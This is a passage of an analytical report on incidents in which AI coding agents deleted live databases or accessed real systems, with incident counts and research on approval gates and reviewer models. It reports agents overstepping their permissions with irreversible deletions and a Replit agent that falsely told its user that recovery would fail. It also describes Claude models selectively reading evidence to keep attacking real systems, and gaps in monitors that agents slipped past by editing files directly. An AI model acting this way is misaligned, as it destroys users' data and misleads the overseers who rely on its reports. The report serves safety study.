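The fullest account is Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026). Grigorev, an engineer, managed the course platform of DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. He describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the platform on the night of 26 February 2026. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

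Grigorev was moving a different website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a tool that builds servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform keeps a record, called the state file, of everything it has built. Before making a change, it compares the description with the record to determine what to create, alter or delete. If the record is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again. Its "destroy" command deletes whatever the record currently lists.

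The agent advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate. He added it to the course platform's Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed computers and left the record on the old one.

| Step | What Grigorev believed | What the agent wrote or apparently assumed | Actual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs Terraform on the new computer | Terraform can find its record online | Nothing exists yet, so Terraform should build it all | The course platform is live, but its record is on the old computer |
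| Grigorev sees a long list of new items and stops the run | Something is wrong, because these systems already exist | Terraform has no record of them | Terraform has already created some duplicates |
| The agent starts deleting duplicates with AWS's own tools | The agent is deleting only duplicates | It has identified the duplicates | Probably as both believed |
| Grigorev copies the old record across and points the agent to it | The agent will use it to compare old items with new ones | The old record should replace the current one | Terraform's record now lists the live platform |
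| The agent switches to "destroy" | Terraform will remove the duplicates it made | This is a "cleaner and simpler" way to remove them | Terraform deletes the live platform, including its database |

Grigorev found out when he checked the course website and it was down. He asked the agent where the database was, and the agent replied that the database had been deleted.

The order of the last two steps caused the loss. Recovering the old record was the right remedy for a missing record, and "destroy" would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates while the record listed nothing else. Once the old record was in place, "destroy" also applied to the live platform. The agent justified the command by saying that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. Grigorev found this logical, but Terraform had also created the live platform, which he wanted to keep.

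Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for confirmation. This command ran with automatic approval, so Grigorev never had to read such a list.

He expected to find a backup from 2 a.m., but the deletion had removed the automatic backups along with the database. Around midnight he paid for faster support, which added about 10 per cent to his AWS bill. Support staff found a copy that he couldn't see from his own account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the loss, and until then he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

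Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent plan and run the commands, and for relying on backups he had never fully tested. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control, and an automated job restores and tests a copy every day.

This is one person's account. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) adds a comment from Grigorev, but Anthropic had not responded to Fortune when the article appeared. It is unclear why the agent replaced the current record when Grigorev wanted only a comparison, though his instruction may have been ambiguous. He is at least unlikely to have exaggerated his own part in the loss.

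### Two ways to delete a volume at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working on the system. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* report Crane's version of events:

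1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software. Crane presumably expected any mistake there to stay there.
2. It ran into a problem with login credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It later wrote that it had guessed this would affect only staging.
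3. The volume held the live database. The agent's access extended well beyond the test environment, and the deletion took nine seconds.
4. The backups disappeared from view as well, and Crane concluded that they were gone.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains why nobody could stop the deletion. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. The agent used an older programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway had designed that interface for scripts, and people who write scripts have normally decided in advance what to delete. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay there too.

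Crane said the deletion had erased the backups, while Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies for disasters. Railway did recover the data, which supports its version, but Computing reports that this took two days. Meanwhile, PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, as Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway's article also promotes its tools for AI agents.

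The agent's explanation is the most quoted part of the story and the least reliable. When Crane asked what had happened, it replied, "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science points out that models generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and that their answers may be skewed towards pleasing the user. An agent would probably apologise to a customer who had just lost a database, whatever the cause. This agent's account of guessing about staging fits what it did, but no independent evidence confirms it.

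### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change, and had told the agent not to act without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, so he believed the data was lost. He tried restoring it himself and got the data back.

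Replit's chief executive confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live database. The agent's output attributed the deletion to panic. The chief executive said the company would automatically separate development and live databases.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shared database could produce such a loss. They built an offline copy of the situation and had the software's tests use the live database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its work would wipe 1,206 records. In a second copy, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 with the temporary one. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened to Lemkin, because the researchers didn't have Replit's logs. But it shows that an agent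 can cause this kind of loss during an ordinary step, without anything like panic.

### Tests on systems that were real

The largest mistake about what was real occurred in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), both the company and the partner that built the tests believed that the model was in a simulation without internet access.

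In that first report, from July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had found a fourth incident and changed its mind. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it says it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements when judging what the model believed. It now describes two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (continuing to pursue a task even when this could cause harm).

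The evidence for the revised view is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original record and made it clearer that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The false instruction therefore can't fully explain what the model did.

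Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic thinks that this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack, and that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The company is judging its own product, but its September assessment is more believable because it is less favourable to the company than the July one. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models.

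### How many incidents are there?

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude, asked to renumber pages, had deleted the professor's syllabus and a year of his lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) says the professor, William Baude, recovered the files through Dropbox's version history, which the agent couldn't reach.

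The most recent count, by Wang and colleagues, covers 253 reports of AI agent incidents first published between January 2025 and October 2026. They used AI models to check each report against the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after correcting details such as a date or number. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two contradicted their sources. One of the two was a report that an agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster's investigation blamed the deletion on human error.

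Of the 199 incidents that met the researchers' criteria for replication, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases). The most common cause was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong system, file path or recipient (23 cases). The researchers put DataTalks.Club in this group.

Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate. People used agents more and journalists had more reason to report failures, so the increase doesn't show that agents became more dangerous. The totals also include companies' own tests, such as Anthropic's, so they would rise if companies disclosed more of those tests.

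A second catalogue, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), lists 487 records up to 5 September 2026, but fewer are relevant here. It includes 92 safety failures with no attacker, of which 87 caused real harm. Of those 92, 44 involved physical autonomous machines that don't use generative AI. A generative AI system itself took the action in only 38 of the 92, and 34 of those caused harm. The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

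Software users' reports suggest that many more failures never reach the news. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found 547 safety incidents in problem reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers rated the severity of 326 of them as high or critical, and 31 per cent involved data loss. People seldom file a report about a job that went well, so these figures don't represent typical use.

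The famous cases may also make recovery seem more likely than it is. Grigorev, Crane, Lemkin and Baude all got their data back. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents harming or exposing files. Where the outcome was known, 23 per cent of cases ended in total loss and another 17 per cent in partial loss.

Counts also depend on who decides what an AI incident is. After a series of outages in early 2026, Amazon said that only one had involved AI, and that AI wasn't the cause. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before a meeting about the outages. Outsiders can't tell whether it was removed to correct a mistake or to hide a cause.

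Early versions of a story can also persist. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway later recovered the data.

### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

Nobody knows how many one-off tasks agents have attempted, so we can't calculate an accident rate from any of these counts. Kumar and colleagues say this about their own catalogue. The 62 harmful incidents would mean one accident in about 16,000 tasks if agents had attempted a million, and one in about 16 million if they had attempted a billion. Unreported accidents would raise both rates by an unknown amount.

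Experiments can supply part of the answer. The accident rate for a given kind of hazard is:

share of tasks that contain the hazard × chance that the agent triggers it

Wang and colleagues estimated how often agents cause harm when a hazard is present by running five current models through 108 reconstructed situations. In the 48 with no attacker, the models caused harm in 20 to 31 per cent of sessions, compared with at most 1 per cent when the researchers removed the hazard. These situations came from incidents that had already happened, so the figures are probably too high for hazards in general. Nobody has measured how often tasks contain a hazard. If agents cause harm in 25 per cent of tasks that contain one, and 1 task in 1,000 does, they would cause harm in 1 task in 4,000. If only 1 task in 100,000 contains a hazard, the rate falls to 1 in 400,000.

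Anthropic's reviews show how much an incident rate depends on the total used, even for a company with complete records. The July review found six harmful runs among 141,006 tests, or about 1 in 23,500. In August the company found a seventh in records the review had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, which gives a rate of about 1 in 69 million. Neither figure is the chance that a model will attack a real system when its instructions wrongly describe that system as simulated, because most of the records didn't involve that situation.

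The best study of everyday use, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what the agent had done. In 90.5 per cent of them, the harm was wasted effort or lost trust, not irreversible damage to a system. The remaining 9.5 per cent is a poor estimate of serious harm, because the AI model's severity grades matched those of human experts only 64 per cent of the time. The study also leaves out any damage that the developer didn't mention to the agent, and most of the sessions were probably ordinary programming, not one-off changes to live systems.

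## How far do the lessons from plants apply to AI agents?

AI agents and startup crews can both fail by taking an action that would be safe if the system were in the state they expect. A guide-word review would have raised the right questions about the DataTalks.Club deletion, though some of the answers depended on facts that neither Grigorev nor the agent had checked. Software also allows protections that plants lack, such as trying a command on a copy first. Most of the comparison is an analogy based on a few cases. Researchers have measured how well people and models review agents' actions, but nobody appears to have tested a guide-word review of an agent's plan.

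### Where the comparison holds

An operator may perform a particular startup step once in 20 years, and an agent doing a one-off task has no earlier run to learn from. At DataTalks.Club, though, each part of the job was ordinary, since engineers move websites and run Terraform every day. The circumstances were new, because the commands were run with two projects in one setup, on a new computer, without the record. The comparison therefore holds for the sequence but not for the individual steps. Plants are similar, since opening a valve is routine even when a startup isn't.

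The closest similarity between plant accidents and AI agent failures is a false belief about the starting state. At Geismar, a supervisor probably opened hot water to a spare reboiler that should have contained only nitrogen. At DataTalks.Club, the agent ran the "destroy" command when Terraform's record should have listed only duplicate resources. Either action would have done little harm if the starting state had been as expected.

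*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) offers some support for this comparison. It gave four models planning problems of 2 to 30 actions. Agents that could have inspected the state before acting didn't, and they most often failed by attempting an action that the current state didn't allow. Coding agents on live systems may behave differently from agents solving formal planning problems. Skipping the check is less excusable for a coding agent, because one command would have listed everything in the Terraform record, whereas the supervisor at Geismar couldn't see inside the vessel.

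Safeguards designed for normal use also fail outside it, both in plants and with AI agents. Railway delayed deletions made through its website, but not those made through the older interface that the PocketOS agent used. Abdelwahab adds that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it control of the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower permissions. The case resembles the level gauge at Texas City, which worked only within the range its designers expected. It is less like the furnace cases, in which crews bypass a safeguard, because nobody had bypassed one here.

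*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap of this kind in auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Auto mode didn't check edits to files inside the project, which made up 36.8 per cent of the actions that changed something. In clean-up tasks, 92.9 per cent of the dangerous actions got through. When their usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the files directly, which had the same effect.

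### Where it breaks down

A plant usually has its startup procedure long before anyone uses it, so a team has time to review it. An agent may write its plan minutes before acting and change it midway. The DataTalks.Club agent switched to "destroy" only after it couldn't finish with AWS's own tools, so a review of the original plan would have missed the step that did the damage. In plants, management of change covers this problem, but it wasn't designed for plans that change within seconds.

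Checking an agent's work only at the end is a poor substitute for checking along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that people who did this had to go back through the whole history to diagnose an error. The finished work may also look fine even when the agent acted unsafely. In tests of agents that work with files and other tools, *AgentS4D* (2026) found 818 unsafe runs with no evidence of a problem in the delivered result. The agent completed the task in 810 of them.

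Nobody can undo a chemical release, but many software steps can be rehearsed on a copy, delayed or undone. Railway's website, for example, collects changes so that users can review them before they take effect. Some agent actions are still irreversible, such as sending a password to a stranger, which restoring a backup can't undo.

An agent can do damage much faster than a plant can. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, while the Texas City tower took more than three hours to overflow after feed resumed. But an agent that pauses for approval usually loses only time, whereas a half-started plant may be dangerous to leave. Some software jobs are also risky to interrupt. If an agent has converted half the tables in a live database, stopping may leave the website broken, so the plan should specify where the agent can safely stop.

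A refinery starts up rarely but repeatedly, so it has a procedure to correct and a record to study. An agent's one-off task may have neither, but the types of action in it do recur. Many jobs involve deleting something, for example, and after one deletion went wrong, Railway changed the interface for all its customers. A software company can therefore learn from an accident even if nobody repeats the same sequence of actions.

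### The DataTalks.Club clean-up, step by step

Nobody wrote the clean-up down as a complete plan. Grigorev's account suggests four steps, the last of which the agent added midway:

1. Identify which items in AWS are duplicates.
2. Delete the duplicates with AWS's own tools.
3. Copy the old Terraform record from the old computer and compare it with the new items.
4. Run "destroy" to remove the remaining duplicates.

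A reviewer would probably have assumed that the live platform was running, that the current record listed only duplicates, and that daily backups existed. The table lists the most useful questions.

| Step | Guide word and question | Possible result | Did the answer depend on the true state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Other than: what if the agent labels a live item as a duplicate? | Step 2 deletes part of the live platform | No. A reviewer could ask for deletion protection on everything live |
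| 2 | Other than: what if the agent deletes the wrong item? | The live database is gone | Partly. Backups look like a safeguard unless someone knows they will disappear too |
| 3 | Out of sequence: what if the old record arrives before the deletions finish? | Later Terraform commands could affect the live platform | Partly. The reviewer must know what the old record lists |
| 3 | As well as: what if the agent also replaces the current record? | "Destroy" now covers the live platform | Partly, for the same reason |
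| 4 | Missing: should the agent first list what it will delete? | Nobody notices the live platform on the list | No. The list would reveal the true state |
| 4 | More: what if "destroy" deletes more than the duplicates? | The live platform is gone | Yes. A reviewer who trusted the assumed record would answer that it couldn't |

"Missing" was the best question for the last step because it leads to a check. A reviewer with a false picture of the record would have given a reassuring answer to "More", even though that question sounds more direct.

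Grigorev later added protections that these questions suggest. He turned on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS, and moved the record to online storage so that changing computers couldn't separate it from the project. He acknowledges that a command can still turn off the deletion protection. An agent with enough access could run that command, much as the worker at Illiopolis bypassed the interlock, so the agent should not have that permission.

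This exercise makes the method look better than it is, because good questions are easy to choose after the loss. Applying seven guide words to four steps gives 28 questions, which would take about 34 minutes at the Phillips team's pace. That is short compared with a day without the platform, but too long for every job an agent does. The review would also have had to resume when the agent proposed "destroy".

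### Do people catch dangerous actions?

Coding agents often ask the user to approve a command before they run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Some users turn the requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom.

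Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for less human approval. An engineer protecting a live database would probably do better, but would face the same stream of requests.

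Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. This is encouraging for advance review, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how well people spot dangerous plans. Someone may reject a safe plan because it solves the wrong problem, and we can't tell from the rate how many dangerous plans people accepted.

Smaller studies suggest that even attentive people miss many errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan before it started and had to approve irreversible actions. Of 31 attempts at three set tasks, 16 still ended with a wrong result. One participant believed from the log that the agent had added three items to an order, but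 the basket held only two.

In the third study, a new display helped participants find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, though with only 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement. Participants who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The last two studies also tested checking after a run, when it is easier in one respect because the reviewer can see what the agent did.

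### Do models do better?

In auto mode, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent nor malicious text in a file could influence the reviewer into approving something. As a result, the reviewer often has no way to check whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up. Anthropic later began giving the reviewer the current state of the files before commands that could discard unsaved changes to code.

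Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on 128 requests that left the target, the possible damage or the risk unclear. In *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the review of whole plans. They had models write harmless plans and insert risks into some of them, then had human experts check the results. They also trained their own reviewer, Safiron.

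In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a different approach. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewing model rejects the changes, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. The table compares the results, though the tests differ in difficulty.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases stopped |
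|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers, Anthropic | One dangerous command per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | The same commands | 89% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes; 10,000 ordinary ones | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, Ji and colleagues | 160 actions in ambiguous tasks | 30% | 32% |
| GPT-5, Huang and colleagues | 671 risky plans and 1,001 harmless ones | 99% | About 95% |
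| Safiron, Huang and colleagues | The same plans | 97% | About 7% |
| Caper, Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks with hidden harm; 102 harmless twins | 84% | 1% |

Auto mode caught many more commands than the paid testers, who refused only six that it allowed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0 per cent with auto mode alone to 89.6 per cent.

The results were much worse on ambiguous tasks, which are probably closer to one-off work. Among the 160 actions that auto mode reviewed, it stopped harmless ones slightly more often than dangerous ones, so its decisions were no better than chance. Counting the file edits it didn't review, it missed 81 per cent of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, so these figures may not describe the current version.

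GPT-5 flagged nearly every plan, so it caught nearly all the risky ones. The false-alarm rates for the whole-plan tests can be calculated from overall accuracy, which was 42.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 94.9 per cent for Safiron. Newer models may do better than GPT-5. Safiron's lead comes partly from its training, because Huang and colleagues inserted risks into the training and test plans in the same four ways. The test is therefore a weak guide to how well Safiron would detect unfamiliar dangers.

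When danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. If 1 plan in 1,000 were dangerous, Safiron would correctly flag about 97 of every 100,000 plans and wrongly flag about 6,700, so only one alarm in 70 would be real. A person would soon stop reading the alarms. An agent can try another approach, so Anthropic treats a false alarm as no worse than one retry.

Reviewing a whole sequence of steps helps more than reviewing only the first. *AgentHazard* (2026) split harmful tasks into steps that each looked innocent. No safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best flagged 27 per cent after receiving all the steps. These tasks involved deliberate harm, so the figures may not apply to accidents.

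Using a separate reviewer is also better than relying on the agent's own knowledge of risk. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) ran 328 test cases on several models. The models passed 60 to 88 per cent of tests on identifying a risk in a specific situation, but only 5 to 26 per cent of tests on acting safely. Having a separate model check the actions significantly reduced the number of risky ones. Asking an agent to apply guide words to its own plan might therefore produce a good list of dangers without changing what it does next.

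### Predicting the result or trying it

Wu and colleagues give an example of why the text of a command isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. The same instruction to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program can delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. To test this, they paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless one that had the same request and command.

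Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it also blocked most of the safe work. A reviewer with only the conversation blocked 62 per cent of the harmless twins, and harm still occurred in 18 per cent of the dangerous tasks. When the reviewer also predicted the command's effects from the files, harm fell to 4 per cent, but it still blocked 62 per cent of the twins. When the reviewer saw the observed effects instead, harm occurred in 8 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked only 1 per cent of the twins.

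A step-by-step review is also a prediction, so it may have the same weakness, although nobody has compared it with rehearsal in this way. Rehearsal was also fast, since the median approval took 3.2 seconds and the isolated copy added about half a second to each allowed command.

Caper could not have properly rehearsed the DataTalks.Club or PocketOS deletions. It blocks network access during the trial because it can't undo effects outside the copy, and both deletions happened on another company's systems. For deletions like these, an engineer needs the service itself to provide a preview or a delay.

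### STPA and agents' tools

STPA doesn't need a written list of steps, so it suits agents that choose their own steps. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In the paper's example, a user adds a private medical appointment that overlaps with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague, revealing the reason.

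Doshi and colleagues adapt the analysis as follows:

1. **People and losses.** The user values privacy, so one loss is the release of private information. Other attendees value prompt notice, so another is a late update.
2. **Requirements.** Emails must leave out private details unless the user agrees, and the agent must tell attendees about every change.
3. **Enforceable rules.** Software outside the agent blocks private data from reaching an unauthorised recipient. It also requires an email to each attendee directly after a change.

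Like an interlock, these rules don't depend on the agent's judgement. Doshi and colleagues checked them with a program that explores every sequence of actions up to a set length. It found leaks without the rules and none with them. Such a program can examine combinations of actions that would take a plant team decades to work through, but it checks only a model of the tools. If someone has labelled a private appointment as public, the rules will let it through.

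Doshi and colleagues show that the approach is feasible but don't measure how many real hazards it finds. They also limit it to agents with a narrow purpose, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. One-off work on live systems often needs agents with a broader purpose.

Models can help with the listing. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that creates a blank entry for each of four ways a control action could be unsafe, and does this for every control action. A model must fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply. When the tool analysed its own design, a stronger pair of models recovered all eight of the researchers' principles for governing such a tool, while a weaker pair recovered three. A program scored the results by matching their wording against the researchers' own list,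 so the test is weak evidence that the tool would find an unknown hazard.

### The case against the comparison

Plant reviews mostly assume that people are trying to do the job properly but sometimes make mistakes. An AI agent may go beyond what the user wanted, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. A better check of the starting state would probably not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, since clearer evidence barely changed what it did. Guide words might identify the harmful action, but they weren't designed for an attacker or an agent that ignores evidence of harm.

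The comparison could also encourage companies to add approval forms when they should be removing the hazard. A refinery can't do without flammable liquids, but an agent testing software can use a temporary database, which removed the danger in the reconstruction of the Replit case. More forms could give people more requests to approve without reading. This objection applies to copying the paperwork but not the reviews, since the Phillips team also recommended many changes to equipment.

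Most failures by agents are far less serious than a refinery explosion, so fully reviewing every task would waste effort. ExxonMobil's method is a better model because its teams set aside the less dangerous steps early. For an agent, that could mean reviewing only steps that delete data, publish something, spend money or change access. This approach is a reasonable inference from plant practice, but nobody has shown that it would catch most of the harm.

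Researchers could fairly easily test whether guide words help people review agents' plans, because Wang and colleagues have already built situations with and without a hazard. One group of reviewers could apply guide words to the plans while another spent the same time reviewing without them. The researchers could then compare how much harm each group prevented and how many safe plans it stopped. Nobody could run this experiment at a refinery, because it would mean restarting the same plant hundreds of times with a hidden fault.
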